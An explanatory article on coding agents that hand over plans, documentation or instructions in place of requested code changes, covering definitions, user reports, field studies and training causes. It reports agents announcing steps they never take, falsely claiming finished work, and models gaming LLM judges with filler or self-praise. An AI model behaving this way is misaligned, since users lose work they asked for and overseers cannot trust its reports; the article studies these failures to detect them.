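# Coding agents that write documentation or plans instead of doing the requested task: causes and detection

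## What it means to write about a task instead of doing it

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop to read files, edit them and run commands. People ask these agents in ordinary language to change software, for example by fixing a bug or adding a feature. Sometimes the agent instead writes a plan for the fix, a document about the feature or a list of steps for the user to carry out, and leaves the program's behavior unchanged.

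Substitution means handing over writing about a task instead of the requested work, when the agent could have done that work. The deliverable is the change or result that the user asked to have by the end of the run. Substitution is hard to define because good software work also involves a lot of writing. Engineers plan before they edit, document what they build and report when something blocks them, so a definition that counts all of this writing as substitution is useless for grading agents.

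### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Whatever that text does to a computer passes through the harness, the program around the model that supplies its instructions and tools, carries out its tool calls and decides when a run ends. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI:

1. The user types a request. The harness adds it to the end of a longer prompt, which already holds general instructions, definitions of the tools, the current working directory and a list of the folders that the agent may write to.
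2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns either a tool call or a message for the user.
3. If the model returned a tool call, such as a shell command, the harness executes it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model. One request can take hundreds of these rounds.
5. When the model returns a message with no tool call, the harness shows the message to the user and stops.

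The stopping rule matters most for substitution because it does not depend on the state of the files. Bolin notes that a software agent's main output is often the code on the user's machine, but a message is what ends each turn. A model that writes "I'll now add the retry logic" and calls no tool has therefore ended its run without adding the logic.

Other harnesses are stricter about how a run ends. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose entire loop takes 18 lines of code. Ark stops when the model chooses the "finish" action, or with an error when it reaches its round limit. Its instructions require the final answer to be a patch, a text that lists the lines to remove from each file and the lines to add.

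During a run, the harness records the agent's tool calls and their results in the action log. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the action log, the agent's messages and any visible reasoning. The work report is the agent's own account of what it did, usually its final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that the agent writes its plan and its report, while the harness writes the log as the calls happen.

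The end state is the files, running services and data as they stand when the run is over. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight-booking agent to show how this can differ from what an agent claims. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

An outcome check tests the end state without relying on what the agent says. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, runs each project's test suite and accepts a solution only if the failing tests now pass and the others still do.

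An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output or trajectory. It can assess open-ended work that no test covers, but its verdicts vary from run to run and people have to calibrate it against human graders. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such a judge with labeling by hand on 99 claims from agents' work reports. The judge accepted 66 claims, while 36 were accepted in the hand labeling.

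Reward is the number a run receives in training, and the model learns to increase it. According to Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, reward usually comes from people's preferences between outputs or from programmatic results, such as whether the generated code passes tests.

### Three conditions

A run is a case of substitution if three things are true of it:

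1. The request asked the agent to carry out the work.
2. The agent could have carried it out with the tools and permissions it had.
3. The run ended with text where the deliverable should be.

The definition needs each of its conditions. Without the condition that the user asked for execution, every plan that somebody wanted would count as a failure, and developers do want plans. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) covers 85 plan files from ten open-source repositories, 66 of them from a single repository, with sections on implementation steps and on the checks that show a task is complete. Some harnesses also offer a plan mode, in which the agent should investigate and propose a plan without making the change. Documentation can also be the whole task, as in Bolin's example of a closing message, which comes from an agent that has added the architecture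 document its user asked for.

An agent with no write access to the repository is not dodging the work when it explains what it would have changed. An evaluator can usually check the agent's permissions in the harness's configuration instead of relying on the agent's word. But a model that writes an essay about a bug because it finds the bug too hard to fix has still substituted writing for the task, provided the task was feasible, since it could have tried an edit and failed. To prove that a test task is solvable, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known working answer that passes every grader.

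Without the last condition, the definition would cover every feasible request, including those the agent fulfilled. Substitution requires that the agent stopped, handed over prose or unapplied code, and left no real attempt at the change in the end state. Requiring only that the deliverable is missing would be too broad, because it would include runs that crashed and patches that do not work.

When a user asks for several things at once, it makes sense to apply the conditions to each part separately. An agent that fixes two functions but only describes the fix for a third has substituted writing for work on the third. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's guide to one of its current models, similarly recommends telling agents that if one part is blocked, they should complete every other part and state exactly what they left out and why.

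The natural time to classify a run is when the harness first returns control to the user, because in a conversation the user can always reply "go ahead" and the agent may then do the work properly. If the user is at the keyboard, writing about the task instead of doing it adds one extra message, and Anthropic remarks that this back-and-forth suits pair programming. In an unattended overnight run, it wastes the night because nobody is there to reply.

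### The forms it takes

In the simplest case, the agent writes its intended steps to a plan file and stops. It can also put the plan in its final message, sometimes as a single sentence describing one step. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that model occasionally ends a turn late in a long session by stating what it will run next, without issuing the tool call. Anthropic's guide to the successor, Fable 5.1, describes the same behavior and a variant in which the model stops to ask permission for a step that the original request already covered.

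Unlike a plan, a documentation file describes the feature as though it already existed. For instance, an agent might write a README section on how the client retries failed requests when no code retries anything. This is probably more damaging than a plan, because a colleague who opens the repository a month later has no reason to doubt the documentation.

An agent that writes instructions leaves the work to the user, who must open the file, replace the function, and run the command. Showing code in the chat without applying it is similar, but in that case the agent has solved the programming problem and skipped only the edit. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* has a rule against telling users to save or copy a file, because the user is on the same machine as the agent.

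In the remaining form, the agent reports work instead of doing it. Its final message describes edits and passing tests that do not appear in the action log.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers who build on that family of models, comes close to listing these forms. Its recommended prompt tells the model that if its final response is a suggested next step, a plan, a request for a routine decision or a set of instructions to execute, it should take those steps itself. OpenAI says its sample prompts respond to behaviours it has seen in these models. This guide and Anthropic's two are therefore direct reports from developers that substitution happens, but none of the three gives a rate.

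### What substitution is not

Planning before acting is often useful, and a plan that precedes the work may look identical to one left in its place. The difference is whether the agent then does the work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which a planning agent with read-only tools writes a seven-part plan to a file. The user approves the plan or sends it back, and after approval the main agent works through the steps with its full set of tools. In its Codex guide, OpenAI says that unless the user asked for a plan, the agent should "never end the interaction with only a plan".

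An agent that completes the task but also writes documentation nobody requested has done too much. The reviewer has an extra file to read or delete, but the agent has made the requested change. Anthropic recommends that Fable 5.1 suggest such documentation at the end instead of writing it.

An agent that honestly reports a blocker has a good reason for not producing the deliverable. The starter prompt in the Codex guide allows a run to end in only two ways, with a concrete edit or with an explicit blocker and a targeted question. A failed attempt produces an edit that does not work, and the remedy is better engineering, whereas an agent that writes about the task instead of doing it has not yet begun the engineering the user wanted.

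False claims of success need the most care because people easily confuse them with substitution. A false claim is a flaw in the agent's report of its work, while substitution is a flaw in the end state, and either can occur without the other.

Studies of real use have so far measured these related failures better than they have measured substitution. In 20,574 coding-agent sessions, Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back or corrected the agent. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, faulty implementation in 17.82% and actions beyond the stated scope in 10.20%, and an episode could have several labels. None of the study's seven categories isolates substitution. A developer's complaint about an unwanted plan could be classified as misread intent or as a violated instruction, so the percentages are of little use for estimating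 how often agents write instead of acting.

### One request, five runs

An invented example shows how the conditions work together. A user asks an agent to "add retries to the HTTP client", which is the part of the program that sends requests to web servers. A retry sends a request again after a temporary failure. The user is plainly asking for a code change, so the deliverable is a client that retries. The agent can edit the files in runs A to D, but in run E the harness gives it read access only.

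| Run | What the run leaves behind | Could the agent make the change? | Text in place of the change? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A patched client | Yes | No | Work done |
| B | RETRY_PLAN.md; client unchanged | Yes | Yes | Substitution |
| C | Code in the final message; client unchanged | Yes | Yes | Substitution |
| D | A patched client and a long summary file | Yes | No | Work done, plus an unrequested document |
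| E | A message reporting no write access; client unchanged | No | Yes | Honest report of a blocker |

If run A's patch contained a bug, run A would be a failed attempt rather than a case of substitution, and an outcome check should catch the failure.

Even if the plan in run B names the right file, chooses sensible waiting times between retries and anticipates every edge case, the client still gives up after the first failure, so the agent has not done the task. If the agent's final message is "Retries are now in place", it has also misreported its work. If the message is "I have drafted a plan, shall I implement it?", the report is true, but the agent has still substituted a plan for the change. In run A, the agent could do the task and still misreport it, for example by writing a sound patch and claiming that all tests pass when it never ran them.

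Whether run C counts as doing the task depends on the harness. Ark gives its model no editing tool. The model returns a patch as its final answer, and the instructions forbid it to claim that the patch has been applied. Valente designed Ark to deliver code in the final message, so the same behaviour in Ark counts as doing the task. In an ordinary harness with an editing tool, code in the chat changes nothing until the user copies it into the files.

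Run D did the requested task because the client retries. Graders who judge by volume may still misclassify it as writing about the task instead of doing it, since the summary file may be twenty times as long as the patch.

The classification of run E is correct only if the agent's report is true. If the agent did have write access, run E is substitution, and the report is also false. If the agent really was blocked, it could usefully have included the patch in its message for the user to apply, but that would not change the classification.

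### When the request is unclear

All five runs start from a request that clearly asks for action. Many real requests are more ambiguous. "Look into the timeout bug" could mean "find the cause" or "fix it", so an agent that returns a diagnosis and no edit has either finished the task or stopped halfway, depending on which the user meant.

When the user describes a problem, asks a question or thinks out loud, Anthropic's guidance for Fable 5.1 treats the assessment as the deliverable and has the agent wait for a request before it applies a fix. Small differences in wording therefore matter. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" as an example of a prompt that gets only suggestions, and "Change this function to improve its performance" as the version that gets edits. The guide notes that the person who asked for suggestions may well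 have wanted the edits.

Whoever sets up the agent can move this line. The same guide offers developers two instructions for unclear cases. One makes the agent implement changes by default, and the other makes it hold back until the user explicitly asks for them. If the user says "look into the timeout bug", a diagnosis with no edit falls short under the first instruction but is correct under the second. What the user asked for therefore depends on the standing instructions and the earlier conversation as well as the words of the request. If the user began the session with "fix everything on this list" and the timeout bug is on the list, then "look into the timeout bug" is a request to fix it.

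Such ambiguity is common. Tang and colleagues found that developers had left a consequential gap in their instructions in 44.10% of the episodes where an agent misread their intent. Anthropic suggests designing tests so that two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. If two experts disagree about whether "look into the timeout bug" requires a code change, an evaluator should reword the task before counting any agent's response to it as substitution.

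## Where the behaviour has been seen, and how often

The prompting guides from OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that coding agents sometimes write about a task instead of doing it, but they don't describe specific runs. Users' bug reports do, though these are anecdotes and usually give only the user's account. The better ones include the tool version and the point at which the agent stopped working.

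### Reports from users of coding tools

The most detailed report comes from Cursor's support forum. In *Agents executing a plan say they will do something then don't*, a user running a build dated 13 January 2026 describes generating a plan in plan mode and then pressing Build, which should make the agent carry it out. By about step 5 of about 20, the agent stopped doing any work. It announced that it was working on step 5 and would continue through step 7, told the user there was nothing more to do, and ended its message. Pressing Build again or asking for the next step produced more announcements. Eventually the agent refused to continue, saying it could not execute the whole plan in a single turn.

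This looks like a clear case of substitution for the steps that the agent announced but never took. The user had asked for execution, and the agent had apparently managed the earlier steps, but it ended each turn by announcing an edit instead of making it. The announcements were also misleading, because nothing runs in the background once the harness has ended the turn.

The cause is much less clear, and the thread closed without a diagnosis. The user read the agent's visible reasoning and thought it was about how to tell them that work would happen, rather than how to do the work. Cursor's staff suspected a prompting problem in plan mode and suggested using the ordinary agent mode or splitting the plan into chunks of five to seven steps. They had open tickets about the switch from planning to building, but had not yet tracked this pattern. The model is also unknown because the user had chosen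 "Auto", which lets Cursor pick the model.

Other users describe agents that wrote reports instead of code. In the Cursor thread *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) lies about doing work*, Joseph_Gonzales asks whether anyone else has had an agent that writes no code and only produces a report saying that the project is completely ready. A participant in another Cursor thread, *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown "Work Summary" Files?*, recalls Claude writing only reports about supposedly finished work, and not a single line of code. In both accounts, the agent also falsely claimed that the work was done. Neither account includes the original request or the action log, so readers cannot check what the agent was asked to do or whether something blocked it.

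Most of that second thread is about a milder problem, in which the agent changes the code but also writes unnecessary documentation. The user who started it had received five documentation files from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after one change to a notification system, and Cursor's staff called such summary files a known issue with Claude models. Rubanskyi (2025), in *Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 is creating a lot of unnecessary .md*, reports the same problem with Rovo Dev, Atlassian's coding agent. Code changes of around 20 lines sometimes came with two or three new files of more than 60 lines each. Counting forum complaints about unwanted Markdown files will therefore mostly turn up cases of this milder problem.

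In 2023 and 2024, before today's coding agents, users complained that GPT-4 left placeholders for them to fill in where the code should have been. This closely resembles substitution, because the model describes a missing part of the program instead of writing it. But GPT-4 is several generations old, so these complaints are useful only as history.

The Cursor and Atlassian reports are also becoming dated, since most of them name models from late 2025. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, still warns of the behaviour, which is some evidence that it continues in newer models.

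### The AI Village

The longest public record of agents writing instead of doing their assigned task comes from outside coding. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, runs the AI Village, in which models from several companies pursue open-ended goals on their own computers. Each agent has internet access, a Google workspace and access to a group chat. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the organisers gave 16 goals to 19 models between April and December 2025. The goals included raising money for charity and running a merchandise store, and each took between 20 and 80 hours.

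AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that on day 43 an organiser told the four agents that at least three of them were writing Google Docs whenever he looked in. He thought they would get much more done if they used their own memory for keeping records. The agents were o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, a Gemini model from Google and a Claude model from Anthropic. Any three of them include models from at least two companies, so the habit was not limited to one developer's models.

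AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* records that five months later, on 6 October 2025, the organisers let the agents choose their own goals for the week, provided they picked "something that doesn't involve creating documents or spreadsheets". The organiser explained that the agents had been doing a lot of this lately. Several agents then built things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made generative art, and o3 worked on a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day. But by the third day Claude Opus 4.1 had turned to an AI ethics framework document and a retrospective on the Village's first 190 days. The account of what the agents did comes from a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AI Digest warns may contain inaccuracies, but the organiser's message is first-hand.

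Tekofsky reports that OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, and that both o3 and GPT-5 were notorious for doing so "for weeks on end". GPT-5.2 had not done this when she wrote. She found that models from late 2025 stayed on task longer and persisted through setbacks, but often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

The Village is badly suited to measuring this improvement because AI Digest ran only one continuing instance of each model, with one accumulated memory. An agent whose notes are full of spreadsheet work may go back to spreadsheets because of the notes, and a fresh copy of the same model might behave differently. GPT-5.2 also came out only in December 2025, so it had much less time to develop such a habit than o3, which the organisers watched for months. Tekofsky describes the Village's results as existence proofs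 and advises caution about generalising from them.

The problem persisted into 2026. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is Kozobarich's account of following the Village as an outside observer after it had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. She found that the agents kept exhaustive records but failed to return to them. They wrote onboarding guides without pointing new agents to them, and recorded lessons that they later had to rediscover. Being able to search the Village's history did not solve the problem.

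Her most striking example is probably not substitution, because the organisers had asked for ideas. They had given the agents a tool for calling on humans to do physical tasks and encouraged them to brainstorm uses for it. Within five minutes, a proposal for a scavenger hunt had grown into an absurd worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an activation schedule across 24 time zones, and o3 had begun a flowchart for it.

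A closer example is a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, in which the agents put more effort into procedures for proving that the campaign was genuine than into reaching donors. The Village's rules limited their outreach by forbidding them to cold-contact people, but Kozobarich argues that they neglected even the outreach the rules allowed.

The models in the Village are general-purpose models from the same families that power coding agents, and the basic pattern is the same, in that the model writes at length instead of producing the result it was asked for. The Village therefore shows that this substitution can arise in long runs with loosely defined goals, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent asked to fix a function.

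First, Village agents often could not do the work. They had to click through graphical interfaces, and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking the wrong buttons. An agent that turns to writing a document after days of this may be blocked, in which case its writing does not meet the feasibility condition. Coding agents mostly work through text commands, which suit language models better. But difficulty cannot fully explain the writing, because the agents on day 43 usually got stuck on sharing and opening the Google Docs too.

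Coding requests also tend to have clearer endpoints than Village goals such as "Reduce global poverty", which has no test suite. Kozobarich attributes much of the agents' behaviour to the lack of any reliable sign that they had finished. The agents also worked in a group and used documents to pass information to one another, a reason for writing that a single agent in a repository does not have. The Village findings probably apply best to long, unattended coding work, because an overnight run with a vague brief resembles the Village more than a ten-minute bug fix does.

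### What developers complain about

Researchers can't tell from forum threads or the Village how common substitution is in coding. They need records of ordinary work, including sessions in which nothing went wrong. The best public source is *SWE-chat*, which Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) built from logs that open-source developers agreed to share. As of September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

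In 25% of sessions in the corpus, the agent wrote none of the code that the developer committed, meaning saved to the project's history. This figure doesn't measure how often agents wrote documentation or plans instead of doing the requested task, because developers often want something other than code. The most common specific purpose of a prompt was to understand existing code or behaviour (18.2%), while 12.1% of prompts were to create new code.

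Baumann and colleagues also had an LLM judge rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. The researchers then read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions. In the most common failures, the user interrupted the agent before it produced anything meaningful, or the agent's work had nothing to do with the request. Substitution was not among the most common failures they named, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a judge might give a reasonable score to a sensible plan that nobody asked for.

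The corpus may also be missing sessions where substitution occurred. The logging tool links each saved checkpoint to a commit, so a session that produced nothing worth committing is probably less likely to appear. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that abandoned sessions could be missing. They calculate that if these made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, average success would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

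Tang and colleagues studied developers' objections in 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat and 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories from coding agents. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted every episode in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer had to correct it. A second pass discarded episodes that the quoted evidence did not support, leaving 16,118 of the original 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

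The researchers sorted the episodes into seven forms. The last column below shows a judgement, based on the study's definitions, of whether each form leaves room for substitution, and nobody has counted the cases.

| Form of misalignment | Share of episodes | Could it contain substitution? |
|---|---|---|
| Violating an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Yes, if the developer said to proceed and the agent stopped at a plan |
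| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Yes, if the developer wanted an edit and got a suggestion |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | Yes, if the agent reported an edit that it never made |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | No, because the agent attempted the work |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | Rarely, if a wrong diagnosis also took the place of a fix |
| Acting beyond the request | 10.20% | Rarely; this is usually the opposite error |
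| Malformed commands or tool calls | 2.87% | No, because the agent attempted an action |

Because the labels overlap, adding up the three "yes" rows would not give a maximum for substitution.

Two findings in the study are close to this behaviour. Among the violated constraints, Tang and colleagues mention agents that ignored requests not to ask for confirmation, so that an agent asks "shall I implement it?" instead of implementing. They also found that 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, or about 6% of all episodes, also involved a violated constraint. In these, the agent reported a condition as satisfied despite visible evidence of a missing artifact or some other unmet requirement. This category would include a run that reported success without producing any code, but also one that produced working code and lacked a single test.

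The "opposite error" in the table is going beyond the request. Agents that did this often treated a question as permission to edit. In one session a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the slide. A developer who pushes an agent hard to act may therefore get unwanted edits instead of unwanted plans.

The study's main limit here is that it includes only failures that a developer objected to in the chat. Developers can easily correct substitution without objecting. If an agent hands over a plan and asks whether to proceed, most people will just type "yes", and the study would miss the failure. It also misses cases where a developer gives up and writes the code without comment.

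The second pass probably removed some genuine cases too. Of the records it rejected, 35.68%, or about 4,900, fell into a category called "invisible agent action". These records claimed that the agent had not carried out a requested action, for example that it "only said it would but did not do it", but the evidence contained only the agent's prose. Many tools show edits and commands outside the chat, so the agent may well have done the work. Rejecting these records was right for a study that valued precision, but it excluded thousands of possible cases of substitution or false reporting that could not be confirmed or ruled out from the logs.

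A further 12.96% of the rejected records, or about 1,800, came from sessions that ended before the agent could finish. Some stop just after the agent acknowledges the task and says it will begin. In the records, a session the user closed at that moment looks the same as one in which the agent announced its next step and did nothing.

### What agents do with documentation

The other way to look for substitution is to start with the writing. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 sessions from SWE-chat and 33,097 pull requests opened by coding agents (a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project).

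Two of their results seem relevant to frequency, and they seem to point in opposite directions. In the sessions, 60.5% of the agents' interactions with documentation involved files meant for the agents. Instruction files, which tell an agent how to work in a repository, accounted for 35.4%, and working notes such as plans and logs for 25.1%. But in the pull requests with several commits that changed both code and documentation, agents changed the code first 4.7 times more often than they changed the documentation first.

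The 60.5% is a share of documentation interactions, which include reading as well as writing and made up only 3.2% of all the events that Gao and Chen extracted. It therefore does not mean that agents spend most of their time writing notes. Agents read or searched for working notes 382 times and wrote or edited them 367 times, so notes in these sessions were being used, unlike the archive in the Village, which went unused. The totals do not show whether agents were reading the same notes they had written.

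The counts also do not distinguish notes by purpose. A plan adds to the 60.5% whether or not the agent then implements it. Gao and Chen left purpose out of their coding scheme because tool calls do not show it. They also used a language model to label the ambiguous files, which produced the working-notes category, and no human has checked those labels. Research on plan files, such as *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, has the same difficulty because the text of a plan cannot show whether an agent carried it out.

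The 4.7 figure compares 2,076 pull requests in which code came first with 440 in which documentation did, and leaves out 1,870 in which both first appeared in the same commit. More importantly, every pull request in the comparison contains code, so the ratio would be the same however often agents wrote a document and never touched the program. The figure does suggest that when agents do both, they rarely write the documentation first.

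About 9.6% of the pull requests in the study changed only documentation, a figure closer to what an evaluator would want than the previous two. The dataset does not show what the developers asked for, and since projects need documentation, many of these pull requests were presumably wanted. The figure also misses plans and instructions that stayed in a chat window, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often agents write documentation or plans instead of the requested code.

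No one appears to have published a measurement of how often coding agents write documentation or plans instead of doing the requested work. SWE-chat records prompts, tool calls and code changes, which are much of the data needed for a first estimate. A researcher could take the prompts that clearly ask for a change, find those after which the agent made no edits, and read the agent's responses to see whether it wrote documentation or a plan instead or honestly reported a blocker.

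The search for edits would need to cover shell commands as well as editing tools. Gao and Chen found that one family of agents does nearly all its file work through shell commands, with the file names inside the command text. Until Gao and Chen wrote code to extract those names, these agents appeared never to have touched a documentation file. A count that relied on the names of editing tools would miss their code edits too, and would record working agents as having done nothing.

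## How training rewards can favour writing over doing

Training can teach a coding agent to write about a task instead of doing it if it rewards well-written text without checking that the requested change exists. Developers usually train a model first to imitate example answers, then on judgements about which answers are better, and then on tasks it practises for a reward. Each stage could encourage this behaviour, but the evidence is indirect because the experiments measure related failures, such as padded answers and unearned claims of success, and many of them used models that only answer questions.

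### Imitating people who could only advise

During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Many written answers to programming questions come from people, such as forum users, who had no access to the asker's computer and could only explain the fix, show code to paste or list commands to run. Early chatbots had the same limitation. A model that learned mainly from such answers would tend to respond to a request for a change with advice. This explanation is plausible, but no published experiment appears to test it on agents, and developers now also train on recordings of agents that call tools.

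Training a model by plain imitation of recorded coding sessions teaches it the bad turns along with the good ones, because turns that users rejected get the same weight as turns they liked. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report on coding-agent rewards by Alibaba's Qwen Team, provides the best recent evidence. The team collected 125,528 trajectories from senior engineers working with a coding assistant, and an LLM judge labelled how the user reacted to each of the assistant's turns. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the reactions were negative and only 3.5% were positive.

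Discarding the rejected turns lowered the model's average score on three benchmarks of real software issues from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because rejected turns still contain a lot of competent work. Span-KTO, a method that pushes the model away from rejected turns and towards approved ones, worked better. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 59.8% of issues after Span-KTO and 54.2% after plain imitation.

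On issues the model failed to solve, a judge rated its communication 26.5% higher and its efficiency 34.5% higher after Span-KTO training. The team attributes this to fewer pointless retries and clearer explanations of the problem. An agent that learns to stop sooner and explain itself well could start writing explanations instead of doing the task. But this model also solved more issues overall, so it does not seem to have learned to do that.

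Even training on users' reactions might fail to discourage agents from substituting writing for the requested work. If a user replies "go ahead" to an unwanted plan, the judge would probably label that reply as neutral or even as approval. Span-KTO imitates neutral turns and reinforces approved ones, so the model would learn to produce more plans. The Qwen Team's results don't show whether this happens, because the team scored six kinds of bad behaviour but did not score substitution separately.

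### Judges who prefer fuller answers

In preference training, people or models compare answers, and the model being trained learns to produce the kind they choose. Chat answers are only text, so a rater may reasonably prefer the longer and better organised one. That preference becomes a problem when the model could have edited a file instead of writing about it.

The documented case closest to substitution is old and comes from a chat model. *SALMON* (2023) describes the training of Dromedary-2, a model built on Meta's LLaMA 2. A reward model scored its answers against written principles. In preliminary experiments, the researchers saw three habits that could raise the score without improving the answer. Dromedary-2 gave high-level advice instead of concrete solutions, praised its own answers, and taught too much, such as by adding similar examples after solving a maths problem. The reward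 also included a length bonus, so the researchers probably intended to encourage longer answers to some extent.

The researchers tested self-praise separately. They took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and added a sentence, apparently to the worse answer, calling the response helpful, accurate and detailed. When guided by helpfulness principles, the reward model picked the better answer in 72.1% of the original pairs but only 17.3% of the altered ones. Guessing would get about 50%, so the praise usually reversed its choice. When the researchers gave the reward model a principle that an assistant should avoid commenting on its own answers, its accuracy on the altered pairs rose to 89.8%.

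In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, or list of criteria, and the reward depended on which criteria an LLM verifier decided the answer met. Three stronger judges then checked the verifier's decisions. A weak verifier wrongly credited answers more often as training went on. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong verifier, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

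The strong verifier did not solve the problem of length. Judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training, because its later answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link the rubric gains to longer answers with more claims, but their evidence is only correlational.

They also found that in 34.6% of the wrongly credited criteria, a verifier treated something unstated or missing as if it were there. A grader with this weakness might read a plan to add retries and give credit as if the retries had been added. But these models only answered questions and had no files to edit, so applying the results to coding agents is a guess.

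### Graders that read instead of running the program

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the behaviour in its higher-scoring attempts at tasks. What the model learns about writing depends on what the grader scores. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), most rewards for software tasks come from running the code, but preference-based rewards are growing fastest.

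A rubric can discourage agents from substituting writing for the requested work if it gives points for making the required edits. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a model writes a rubric for each software issue, and the rubric can name the relevant files and the kind of edit required. A plan with no edit would lose points on such a rubric. If the rubric instead rewarded a clear explanation that considers edge cases, a good plan could earn most of the points.

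An LLM judge may reward a model for saying it will solve a problem, even if it never does. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run on reasoning questions in which a judge compared each response with a reference answer. The judge kept marking responses correct after the model stopped solving the problems and produced only short openers, such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step."

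Zhao and colleagues then submitted "Thought process:" as the entire answer to a set of questions from many subjects. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the failed run, accepted it 67.0% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9% and Claude 4 only 0.5%. These judges are now old and the model had no tools, but the accepted answer closely resembles the output of an agent that announces its next step and stops. The result also shows that a judge can reward empty text without having a bias toward long text. The researchers largely fixed the weakness by training new judges on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers.

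*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a case closer to agent training. The Qwen-AgentWorld model simulates an agent's environment by predicting what the computer would return after an action, such as a terminal command. An LLM judge scored its predictions from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. During training, the model learned to insert assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

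To defend against this, the developers tied part of the reward to programs that check correctness, had the judge require exact matches wherever the right output is predictable, and showed the judge only the simulator's prediction, not its reasoning. The case shows that reinforcement learning can discover phrases that sway a judge, even one with a detailed rubric. It is not a case of substitution, though, because the simulator's task was to produce text.

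Yang, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an evaluator that credits stated success may reward the report instead of the work. They cite Advani's finding that judges can rely on confident closing language. But they also cite tests by Zheng and colleagues in which a GPT-4 model compared answers, and fixed persuasive responses that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of the comparisons. A plan written for the task is much more specific, so a judge would probably reject it less often.

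### When doing the work pays

A simple model shows how much a grader's interest in text could matter. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agent can either attempt the change or write about it. An attempt succeeds with probability p, while writing never produces the requested change. The reward has three parts:

- The outcome is worth 1 if the change works and 0 if it does not, multiplied by a weight `w_o`.
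- The text gets a quality score, `t_do` after an attempt and `t_write` after writing only, multiplied by a weight `w_t`.
- The reward subtracts the cost of effort, which is `c_do` for an attempt and `c_write` for writing only.

An attempt therefore earns `w_o × p + w_t × t_do − c_do` on average, and writing earns `w_t × t_write − c_write`. Setting the first above the second and solving for p gives the condition under which doing the work pays:

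`p > [w_t × (t_write − t_do) + (c_do − c_write)] / w_o`

Suppose the outcome weight `w_o` and the text weight `w_t` are both 0.5. The text scores 0.8 if the agent only writes and 0.6 if it attempts the change, since a polished plan may read better than a hurried summary of edits. Writing carries a penalty of 0.05 and an attempt carries a penalty of 0.15. The threshold success rate, above which an attempt has the higher average reward, is then (0.10 + 0.10) / 0.5 = 0.4. If the agent would succeed 30% of the time, the average reward is 0.30 for an attempt and 0.35 for writing, so training favours writing. If the grader scores only the outcome, with `w_o` = 1 and `w_t` = 0, the threshold falls to 0.1.

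The threshold changes with the way the grader combines its scores:

| How the grader scores the run | Doing pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| Outcome and text, equally weighted | 0.40 |
| Outcome alone | 0.10 |
| Outcome and text, but text counts only if the change works | 0.125 |
| Outcome alone, but the grader accepts 30% of plans as finished work | 0.40 |
| Outcome alone, but the grader accepts 30% of plans and 30% of failed edits | 0.14 |

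In the third row, text earns a reward only if the task succeeds, so good writing cannot make up for a missing code change. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends this kind of design and advises against weighted sums that let other scores offset failed execution.

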